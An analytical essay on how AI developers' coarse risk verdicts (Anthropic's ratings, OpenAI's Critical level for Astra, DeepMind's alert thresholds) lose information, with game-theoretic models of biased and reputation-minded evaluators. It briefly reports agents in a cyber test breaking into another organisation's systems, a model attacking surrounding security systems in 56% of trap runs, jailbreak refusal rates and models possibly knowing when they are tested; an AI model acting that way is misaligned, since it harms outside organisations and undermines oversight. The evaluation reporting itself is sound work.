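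An overall risk level can take more than two values, so it could in principle preserve much of the information that a pass-fail verdict discards. In practice, Anthropic has used only a few labels. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as very low, but higher than for previous models. Opus 4.6 had the same "very low" rating, so readers could tell that the risk had grown only from the added comparison.

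In the system card for the same model, the document that it publishes with a release, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the AI research threshold. The verdict had the same form as earlier ones, but Anthropic held it "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason for the verdict was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to outsiders, because the model did so well on the tasks that evaluators can score.

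Under Blackwell's rule, a verdict adds nothing for a reader who already has all the evidence behind it. Here the published scores were only part of the evidence. The staff's experience suggested the opposite conclusion, so readers learned something from the verdict they could not have worked out from the scores. This will happen more often as tests become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones. Publishing every score would not then replace the evaluator's judgment, although readers would still want to know how confident the evaluator was and why.

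Anthropic published its second general risk report on 14 August 2026. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report's detailed argument supported "very low", but Anthropic published "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The single rating therefore combined Anthropic's risk estimate with its confidence in that estimate.

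Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose a developer is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. Some incidents then lead it to think there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the problem and the true figure is 5%. The most likely figure is still 0.1%, but the weighted average is now about 0.6%, six times higher. A worse rating is therefore right for a reader who must act immediately, but it does not show whether the models themselves have become more dangerous.

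In the same report, a loss of confidence changed the rating for misalignment but not the one for automated research. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the research level stayed at "low" but "with noticeably less conviction", because the best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score near the top. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse for a reason unrelated to what the models could do. Anthropic had discovered that its filters had not covered exchanges with contractors for eleven months, and it revised its February verdict, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

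Anthropic also has not always used the words as steps on a fixed scale. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that its overall assessment for alignment "remains that risk is low". In August, it presented "low" as an increase from "very low". Someone who had read only the June card could reasonably have thought the August rating was unchanged.

The final risk level in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on a long chain of graded claims. The *Risk Report* argues that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. One careful reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance of misalignment that the safeguards don't stop. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, nine times as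 much. The report contains many more such phrases.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the AI research threshold, though it called this assessment "uncertain". The next day it told the American securities regulator that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. The card concerned one model, while the filing rested on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, so investors had more notice than customers who had read only the system card.

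### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development.

A model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. Without human help, it can find flaws of every severity, unknown to the makers, in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. The company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

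OpenAI made its final decision on 1 September, concluding that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It published several of the results behind this decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used much less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

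Specialists also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections. The model built a browser attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are much more informative than the word "Critical", but readers cannot calculate the verdict from them. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on Astra's skill, because the test had no harder tasks. The definition requires success against "many" systems without fixing a number, and OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. Another evaluator could have accepted every result and still waited for success against a third or a tenth system before reaching the same verdict. OpenAI had at least moved beyond a two-valued message in August, when it told readers that Astra lay somewhere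 between a clear High and a confirmed Critical, which gave them some warning of the verdict.

OpenAI issued a second verdict at the same time: Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This verdict matters more to most readers because it allows the release. Alongside it, OpenAI published how often Astra refused forbidden cyber requests when testers used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

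Those figures let readers estimate how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, which the word "sufficiently" does not. If each of ten independent attempts had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Neither result is a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other safeguards that operate after the model's own refusal. But a hospital or a bank could use these results to ask OpenAI how much the other safeguards have to block.

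OpenAI also published results on how the model behaves without a malicious user. After AI agents taking a cyber test broke into another organisation's systems, the company set traps in a simulated version of the test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra attempted them in none.

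Because of this level, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. As the release approached, it limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that the new safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Even companies that do no security work therefore had a reason to care about the verdict and how close the decision had been.

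### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer took no further measures. In the September 2025 version, the company's evaluators also use lower alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

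According to Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models (2025), for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, but evaluators judged that it had not reached the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. It also published how many cyber challenges Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved at each level of difficulty.

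An alert threshold gives readers a warning that a run of passes does not. In the earlier series of models at 1, 2 and 4%, a line at 3% would have triggered an alert at the third model, and readers could have started building safeguards before the fourth one failed. The extra line is less useful for comparing models within the middle band, because a model that has just passed the alert threshold gets the same label as one that is nearly critical. Evaluators also still need to know where to place the lower line, and Anthropic's trouble with its scaling buffer suggests that this is difficult.

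### What readers get beside the verdict

All three companies publish graded evidence as well as verdicts, so the verdicts do not completely hide the evidence.

| Company | What it has done when it could not rule out a crossing | Examples of the graded evidence it has published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Applied the safeguards as a precaution, or wrote the risk argument that a crossing would have required | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials in biology, automated test scores, a staff survey, examples of the model's shortcomings as a researcher |
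| OpenAI | Announced that it could not rule out the level, ran more tests and delayed parts of development and release | Scores on attack-building tests, descriptions of working attacks, refusal rates, rates of unauthorised behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | Used an alert threshold to start work on safeguards early | Cyber challenges solved at each level of difficulty |

Anthropic's 186-page August report includes a section on the limitations of its misalignment argument, such as the possibility that models know when they are being tested, and a review of that argument by Claude itself. An expert who has a week to read the report can learn a great deal from it. A board member or customer will probably learn the level from a headline, which in August was a one-word change.

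Even an expert reader does not see everything, because Anthropic removes some passages from the public version of its reports to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. It marks where it has done so. In some cases outsiders have seen more. METR, for example, used non-public material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. When a judgment comes from months of working with a model, as it did for Mythos Preview, there may be no document an outsider could use to check it.

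Verdicts are even harder to compare over time, because the thresholds change. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. By November the threshold was replacing Anthropic's whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. Anthropic also revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. A month later it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called the judgment much less clear. It still held the same judgment "with some uncertainty" for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic publishes each version of the policy and marks the changes, so a patient reader can find out which threshold applied, but someone who saw only the verdicts could assume the thresholds had stayed the same.

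### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics of the February 2026 rewrite were concerned mainly with what Anthropic had stopped promising. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under the new policy, Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no other company will soon have such a model. That condition will rarely hold while several companies have similarly capable models.

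Chris Painter of METR called the change understandable but told *Time* magazine that he worried about losing yes-or-no thresholds. Without them, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This is a serious objection to replacing verdicts with long reports, because a move from "very low" to "low" obliges nobody to do anything, and a company can make several such moves without having to make a decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects companies to reword thresholds when their models cross them. He was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

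Anthropic replies that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admits in the policy that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that keeping the old structure would have tempted it to define the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in an essay. He argued that firm requirements had spurred useful work when they were demanding but achievable, as with defences against jailbreaks, and had created bad incentives when they were not.

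The company can also still pause when it chooses, and it did so in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed a release because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for a more capable model, and that it restricted its own staff's use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The decision shows that Anthropic can hold back a release under the new policy even when doing so is costly. It does not resolve the critics' main objection, because an outsider could not have predicted the delay from the policy or held Anthropic to it.

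The rewrite may also have made Anthropic more willing to admit that a model has crossed a high threshold. Under the old rule, that admission could have forced the company to stop, but the consequences are now much milder. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold based on expected progress, before any of its models had clearly done so. That would fit Karnofsky's point about incentives. But Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for its stock-market listing, where companies can face legal claims for misleading investors about important risks, so legal risk alone might explain it.

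## Why an evaluator with its own interests sends coarse messages

If the consequences of a verdict affect what a developer is willing to declare, readers have to allow for the developer's interests when they interpret what it declares. An outside evaluator that hopes for more work from the same developer may also want readers to be slightly less alarmed than the facts warrant. Readers who suspect this won't take its reports at face value, and the evaluator knows this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can still get through. In their theory, the evaluator reports only a range that contains its finding, even if it knows the exact figure and could write anything.

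### Why exact reports break down

In a simple version of the theory, an AI model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, and the reader at first considers every value equally likely. The evaluator learns the exact value and sends a cheap-talk message, which the reader cannot check. The reader then decides how strongly to respond, for example by restricting use of the model.

The reader wants the response to equal the danger, but the evaluator wants it lower by a fixed amount, b. If the danger is 0.80 and b is 0.05, the evaluator prefers a response of 0.75. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted. The reader knows b but not the danger.

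Suppose an evaluator wants the reader's estimate of danger to be 0.05 too low. If the reader believes every exact figure, the evaluator will report a danger of 0.80 as 0.75. The reader could correct for this by adding 0.05 to every report, but the evaluator would then report 0.70 to get 0.75. Whatever the reader adds, the evaluator subtracts that amount plus another 0.05, so exact reporting is never stable.

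In an equilibrium, neither side wants to change its strategy while the other keeps to its own. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium divides the scale into intervals. The evaluator reports which interval its finding is in, and the reader responds at the midpoint, which is the average danger in that interval. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

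Intervals work because they prevent the evaluator from telling a small lie. The evaluator would like to lower the response by 0.05, but the next message down might lower it by 0.40, which is much more than the evaluator wants.

The same reasoning determines where each cut between intervals falls. An evaluator whose finding is exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred the lower message, so would an evaluator with a slightly higher finding, and the cut would move up. Indifference means that the response the evaluator wants, which is b below the cut, is halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals. The lower midpoint is half the lower interval's length below the cut and the upper midpoint is half the upper interval's length above it, so the upper interval must be 4b shorter than the lower one.

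With N messages, the average interval has length 1/N. Each interval is 4b shorter than the one below it, so the top interval has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This length must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) derives the same condition for an adviser who wants a higher response than the reader does, which makes the intervals longer towards the top. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) work through the version where the adviser wants a lower response.

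### How a pass-fail verdict arises without a rule

The table shows the most detailed equilibrium for several values of b. Its last column gives the share of the reader's original variance that the messages remove.

| Evaluator's bias, b | Number of messages | Cuts | Models that get the most reassuring message | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 36% | 92% |
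| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 53% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% | 0% |

At b = 0.1, the evaluator issues a pass for every danger below 0.70 and a fail for every danger above it. It can credibly say no more than that, even though nobody has required a pass-fail verdict. The reader responds at 0.35 to a pass and at 0.85 to a fail. An evaluator that finds a danger of exactly 0.70 wants a response of 0.60, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent. If it finds 0.65, it wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it issues a pass. If it finds 0.75, it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it issues a fail. In both cases, reporting the true interval serves its own interest.

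A pass-fail verdict is the most detailed message possible when b is between 1/12 (about 0.083) and 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, every finding leads to the same message, so the reader learns nothing.

The evaluator's bias determines the actual cutoff, regardless of the threshold in the developer's framework. If the official threshold is 0.5 but its wording is vague, an evaluator with a bias of 0.1 will write "below" for a model at 0.6. Experienced readers will understand "below" to mean "below 0.7". As the bias grows, more models pass and a pass becomes less informative.

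Alarming messages are more precise than reassuring ones. At b = 0.05, the worst grade covers only dangers from 0.87 to 1, while the best covers those from 0 to 0.53. Readers therefore have some reason to give more weight to an evaluator's bad news, such as OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached the Critical level, than to its passes.

The bias can also change while the evidence stays the same. Jain and Roy give the example of a regional manager who wants a larger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. After a good demand forecast, headquarters has less reason to believe what she says about local suppliers and crews, even though the forecast is unrelated to them. A developer's assurances may likewise become less credible as the value of its next launch rises.

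The number of messages in the table is a maximum. If readers ignore every report, the evaluator has no reason to make its reports informative, and readers are then right to ignore them. This "babbling" equilibrium exists at every level of bias. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the most detailed equilibrium before the evaluator saw its results. A history of distrust could still leave them with a worse one.

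The evaluator's bias doesn't make readers calmer on average. With the cut at 0.70, the reader's average response is 0.5, the same as the average danger. The lost detail also hurts the evaluator. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the evaluator's average loss as the reader's loss plus b². At b = 0.1, this is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if the evaluator could report exact figures and readers believed them. A biased evaluator would therefore benefit from a way to prove its reports were honest.

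### Why a finer scale does not help

Suppose a regulator wants more detail from the evaluator with a bias of 0.1 and introduces three grades: green for dangers below 0.35, amber from 0.35 to 0.70, and red above that. At first, readers take the grades literally and respond at the midpoints, which are 0.175, 0.525 and 0.85. If the evaluator finds a danger of 0.40, it wants a response of 0.30, which is closer to 0.175 than to 0.525, so it reports green. By the same calculation, every model from 0.35 to 0.45 gets green instead of amber, and every model from 0.70 to about 0.79 gets amber instead of red.

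Readers eventually notice the shift and respond more strongly to each grade, so the evaluator shifts its grades again. If the two sides keep adjusting in turn, red covers only dangers above about 0.95 after four rounds, and by the seventh round the evaluator no longer uses it. Green and amber then settle on either side of 0.70, the same threshold that separated pass from fail. In the meantime, readers who take the grades literally are too relaxed about some dangerous models.

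The evaluator could also use every grade without conveying any more information. On a ten-point scale, it might pick a grade from 1 to 7 at random whenever the danger was below 0.70, and readers would learn to treat all seven alike. Dean points out that the labels have no meaning of their own in this theory, so the names of football teams would work as well.

When the evaluator's interests cause the coarseness, readers gain more from reducing the conflict of interest than from adding grades to the scale. Halving the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 adds a third credible message and raises the share of variance removed from 63% to 81%. But nobody has measured this bias for an AI evaluator, so the theory can't predict how many grades an evaluator could use credibly.

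### A certifier that the seller pays

Even an evaluator that never lies may choose to send coarse messages. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that charges sellers to test their products. It commits in advance to a fee and to what it will reveal. In one class of markets, its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

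Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers know their own quality, and buyers pay the average quality they expect. If the certifier passes everything above 0.5, a certified product sells for 0.75 and an uncertified one for 0.25, so a certificate is worth 0.50. If it passes everything above 0.01, the prices are 0.505 and 0.005, and a certificate is still worth 0.50. The certifier prefers the lower standard because it can charge the same fee to nearly twice as many sellers.

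*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) explains that sellers pay for a certificate because they fear that, without one, buyers will mistake their product for one of the few terrible ones. Buyers learn almost nothing, since they still expect a certified product to be about average. Exact scores would earn the certifier much less, because sellers with low scores would not pay for them. With a single fee, the certifier would earn the most by charging 0.25, which only the half of sellers scoring above 0.5 would pay. That brings in 0.125 per seller on average, instead of nearly 0.50.

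The fixed fee is essential to this result. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a certifier that may charge more for better certificates can earn its maximum profit while revealing everything. But an AI evaluator that earned more for better verdicts would have a reason to inflate them, a problem that also worries regulators of credit ratings. Pollrich and Strausz also find that coarse certificates do not make trade less efficient, but they assume that every sale is worthwhile, whereas readers want evaluations of AI models because some releases may not be.

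Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but it may not if the seller chooses the test and can hide the result. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass-fail tests are then likely to dominate, with standards too low to be as informative as possible. Buyers judge a seller that discloses no result by the results it might be hiding. Merging all the good results into one "pass" doesn't change what the seller hides, so the seller loses nothing on average by choosing a simple test, and may save money.

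Requiring certifiers to publish exact scores would remove the coarseness, because they have the scores and can prove them. But it could leave readers less informed if testing is voluntary. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's example, sellers' quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each seller faces a fixed cost of applying. If that cost is 0.4, only sellers above 0.8 apply for an exact score, and the scheme removes about half of the reader's uncertainty about quality, measured as variance. If the certificate is instead pass-fail with a cut at 0.5, every seller above the cut applies, and the scheme removes 75%.

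Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that environmental labels fit their theory. Of 174 voluntary labels, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator that insisted on publishing every score might lose some access to developers' models.

### Evidence that readers can check

Frechette (2017) separates theories of communication by whether readers can verify a message and whether the sender can commit to a reporting rule. In cheap talk, neither is possible. In theories of persuasion, the sender commits to a rule before it knows the facts. In theories of disclosure, the sender makes no commitment but sends evidence that readers can verify, so it can withhold information but cannot lie.

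Verifiable evidence can overcome even a large conflict of interest. Suppose every developer has a danger score that it can show or hide but not fake. The developers with the safest models show their scores. Readers then assume that the hidden scores are worse on average, so the developers with the safest remaining models also prefer to show theirs. This continues until only the most dangerous model's score is hidden, and readers can infer it from the developer's silence. Economists call this unravelling.

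Silence reveals a bad result only if readers know that the developer has a score. DeMarzo and colleagues cite work by Dye from 1985 showing that if some developers might have no result, those with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for them. For example, if danger is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and readers think there is only a 10% chance that a developer has no result, developers with danger scores above about 0.76 do best by staying silent.

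AI developers can use confidentiality as a similar excuse. When a developer withholds part of a biological test, readers cannot tell whether the missing part contains dangerous instructions or an embarrassing score, even if the developer marks each deletion, as Anthropic does.

Whether a finding can be checked also depends on who is reading. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. A developer can reproduce a failure that testers demonstrate, without taking their word for it. The public may read about the same failure in one sentence of a system card, sometimes based on material it will never see. The public can check the result of a cyber test that anyone can rerun, but confidential biological trials remain cheap talk to the public, backed by whatever penalties the developer would face for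 lying.

An evaluator's commitment to honest reporting can also be fragile. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) examines certifiers that a producer could bribe but that stay honest to protect their future business. In some cases, a less precise disclosure rule helps them resist bribes. An AI safety evaluator in that position may need to report less detail to stay honest.

### Several evaluators and known biases

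Readers can also compare reports from several evaluators. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) shows that two experts can credibly tell the truth even when neither could alone. Both choose the same experiment and see the same result, so if their reports differ, at least one of them lied. The reader doesn't know which one, but can respond in a way that leaves both worse off than if they had told the truth.

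AI evaluations rarely offer such a clean comparison, because honest teams can get different scores under different test conditions, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone lied. Lu (2017) finds that even several experts send messages that give only a range when the equilibrium must withstand small errors in what they observe. Readers do better with experts whose biases are small and in opposite directions. Two evaluators that both want the developer's next contract are biased in the same direction, so a reader might learn more from adding a sceptic who does not want the contract. *Communication with Multiple Senders*, by Vespa and Wilson, reports a laboratory experiment in which people usually shared only part of their information and exaggerated, even though full disclosure was possible in theory.

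Readers can correct for an evaluator's known bias only if the evaluator does not adapt to the correction. If an automated test always reads 0.05 too low, readers can add 0.05. This doesn't work if an evaluator expects the correction and lowers its figures further.

Readers can avoid this problem by committing in advance to how they will respond. Jain and Roy compare cheap talk with a rule that lets the expert choose the action within a limit. If an evaluator has a bias of 0.1, the reader could promise to accept any level of safeguards it recommends that is at least 0.1. The evaluator then recommends the level it wants, which is usually 0.1 too low, and the reader's average loss is about 0.009, compared with 0.031 with pass-fail messages. But when the evaluator recommends 0.6, the reader can infer that the danger is 0.7 and will be tempted to respond at that level. If the evaluator expects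 the reader to break the promise, it will go back to understating the danger.

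## Why fear for reputation makes messages coarser

An evaluator that doesn't care how a reader responds may still hold back detail, because it wants readers to think it is good at its job. Readers may later compare its reports with what happened, and the evaluator can lose standing and future work if a report looks wrong. This risk pushes reports towards whatever seems most likely to look right later, whereas the bias in Crawford and Sobel's theory pushes every report in one direction.

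### An evaluator that wants to look well informed

*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who cares only about seeming well informed. Neither the expert nor the reader initially knows how able the expert is. The expert sees some evidence and sends a cheap-talk message. The reader later learns the truth and revises their opinion of the expert's ability, and that opinion determines the expert's payoff.

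Suppose the expert is an evaluator testing an AI model. The model's true safety, x, runs from −1 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). The evaluator's signal, s, runs from −1, the strongest evidence of danger, to 1, the strongest evidence of safety. The evaluator's ability, t, is between 0 and 1. The probability density of each signal is (1 + stx)/2.

If t is 0, the density is 1/2 for every signal, so the signal carries no information about the truth. As t rises, signals on the same side as the truth become more common. In a simpler version where a model is either safe (1) or dangerous (−1), an evaluator of ability 0.5 is three times as likely to get a signal of 1 from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

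If readers believe the signal was m and the truth turns out to be x, the evaluator's payoff is mx/(1 + mxE[t]), where E[t] is the ability readers expected beforehand. The payoff is positive when m and x have the same sign, and it is proportional to the change in readers' average estimate of the evaluator's ability. When E[t] is 0.5 and readers believe the signal was 0.8, the evaluator gains 0.57 if the model is safe and loses 1.33 if it is dangerous.

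### Why the strength of the evidence disappears

In an example of the two-truth version, readers initially think the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and they consider every level of evaluator ability equally likely. An evaluator with a signal of 0.8 thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is safe. If readers take the evaluator's report literally, it can expect the following results.

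| Signal the evaluator seems to have | How often readers expect it to be right | Estimated ability if the model is safe | Estimated ability if it is dangerous | Average, given a 70% chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | 70% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An evaluator with a signal of 0.8 does best by seeming to have a signal of about 0.42. If it honestly reports 0.8, readers correctly expect it to be right 70% of the time, so on average its reputation stays the same. If it reports 0.42, readers expect it to be right only 60% of the time, and it will do better than they expect. The gain is small but enough to make honest reporting unstable. With an even prior, every evaluator whose signal isn't zero wants to understate it.

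Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that the evaluator in this model can convey at most two distinct messages. With an even prior, these are "probably safe" for positive signals and "probably dangerous" for negative ones. They convey the direction of the evaluator's evidence but not its strength, so a reader who gets the first message raises their estimate of safety from 50% to 62.5% whether the evaluator's own estimate is 51% or 75%.

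A third message fails because evaluators near the border between a milder and a stronger message always prefer the milder one. Suppose readers want "fairly safe" to mean a signal from 0 to 0.5 and "very safe" to mean a signal above 0.5. An evaluator with a signal of 0.5 expects to gain from "fairly safe", which understates its evidence, and to lose from "very safe", which overstates it. At first, only evaluators with signals above about 0.96 would choose "very safe". Once readers understood that, even an evaluator with a signal of 1 would do better with "fairly safe", so nobody would use "very safe".

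In Crawford and Sobel's theory, an unbiased evaluator can report exactly, but in this reputational model it can send only two messages. That limit holds even if the evaluator also cares about the reader's decision, provided that reputation matters enough. But it depends on the details of the signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen constructed an example with three messages by assuming that an evaluator whose evidence is pure noise tends to get extreme results, which makes moderate reports look more competent. A companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), covers a much wider range of cases and shows that full honesty fails in all but a few special ones.

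### When readers already expect one answer

Most readers probably assume that a new model is below any catastrophic threshold, because most models have been. If they think the model is 95% likely to be safe, even an evaluator with the strongest possible evidence of danger has reason to hide that evidence.

When average ability is 0.5, a signal of −1 triples the odds that the model is dangerous. The evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is safe falls from 95% to 86%, so it still expects the model to turn out safe. It best protects its reputation by appearing to have a signal of about 0.86 in favour of safety. If readers took reports literally, honestly reporting the warning signal would on average lower their estimate of the evaluator's ability from 0.50 to 0.36, while falsely reporting the 0.86 signal would raise it to 0.53.

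Readers who understand these incentives learn nothing from the reassurance and still put the chance that the system is safe at 95%. An insurer that demands extra safeguards when the chance of danger is above 10% therefore doesn't demand them, even though the evaluator puts the chance at 14%. The evaluator gives the reassurance because it thinks a warning will probably look mistaken, not because it wants to help the developer.

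In this example, an expert can send informative messages only if readers' initial estimate is between about 49% and 51%. A better reputation widens that range, but no expert can say anything credible if the initial estimate is below one-third or above two-thirds.

Evaluators with cruder evidence can be more credible. An evaluator with a graded finding can understate it slightly, but one with a yes-or-no finding can misreport it only by reversing it, which is riskier. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider an expert whose evidence can have only two values. With an average ability of 0.5, this expert can report honestly whenever readers initially give the claim being assessed a probability between 25% and 75%.

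The evidence in these examples is also never very strong. If the signal follows a bell curve, a rare result can be overwhelming evidence, and Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the evaluator can then still send some informative message, whatever readers believed beforehand. A working cyberattack might be a hundred times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Seeing one would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 84%, so the evaluator would expect a warning to help its reputation.

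If the evidence raises the chance that a model is dangerous to only 30%, a pass is still more likely than a fail to look right. An evaluator worried about their reputation therefore has a reason to pass the model, even though a reader who would act on a 5 or 10% chance needs to know about the 30%. This incentive does the most harm when the evidence is moderately worrying, as it often is in biology uplift trials.

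Concern for reputation can also make evaluators agree with each other. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their job-market reputation may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. They argued that this happens only if good managers receive similar signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) found in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that this similarity is unnecessary except in special cases.

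In the two-truth example, a single report is enough to start a herd. The first evaluator's "probably safe" raises readers' confidence in safety from 50% to 62.5%. That level is outside the narrow range in which a second evaluator of the same average ability can report credibly. If nine more evaluators then report "probably safe", readers should stay at 62.5%, even if several of the nine have found evidence of danger.

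### When only one answer can be proved wrong

The discussion so far covers cases where people find out whether a model is harmful, whatever the evaluator says. But if a developer holds back a model after a warning, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm.

In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. They assume that a safe recommendation leaves the expert's reputation unchanged because it produces no visible success or failure. If the expert recommends the risky option and the client follows the advice, everyone sees the outcome.

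The expert recommends the risky option only when the expected gain in reputation at least equals the expected loss. If a visible failure lowers the expert's reputation nine times as much as a success raises it, the expert must be at least 90% confident of success, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 balances a 10% chance of losing 9. In general, the cutoff is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. An extra reward of 2 for success, measured on the same scale, would raise the gain to 3 and lower the cutoff to 9/12, or 75%.

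For an AI evaluator, the risky option is usually to pass a model, and the ratio could easily be more than nine. Suppose half of evaluators are good, and 1% of the models they pass cause harm, compared with 5% for poor evaluators. If a passed model causes no harm, readers' confidence that its evaluator is good rises from 50% to 51%. If the model does cause harm, their confidence falls to 17%. The loss is about 32 times the gain, so an evaluator whose reward rises in proportion to readers' confidence will pass a model only when at least 97% sure that the model will cause no harm.

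That cutoff depends on the evaluator's reputation, not on how bad the harm would be. Failing a model with a 4% risk is overcautious if the harm is a few wrong answers, and passing one with a 2% risk is reckless if the harm is an epidemic.

Lukyanov and Vlasova also found that the most respected experts may be the most cautious. This happens if the damage from a failure grows with an expert's standing and the benefit of a success doesn't grow in proportion. If the ratio of damage to benefit rises from nine to nineteen, for instance, the cutoff rises from 90% to 95%. A new evaluator might therefore pass a model that an established one would fail on the same evidence.

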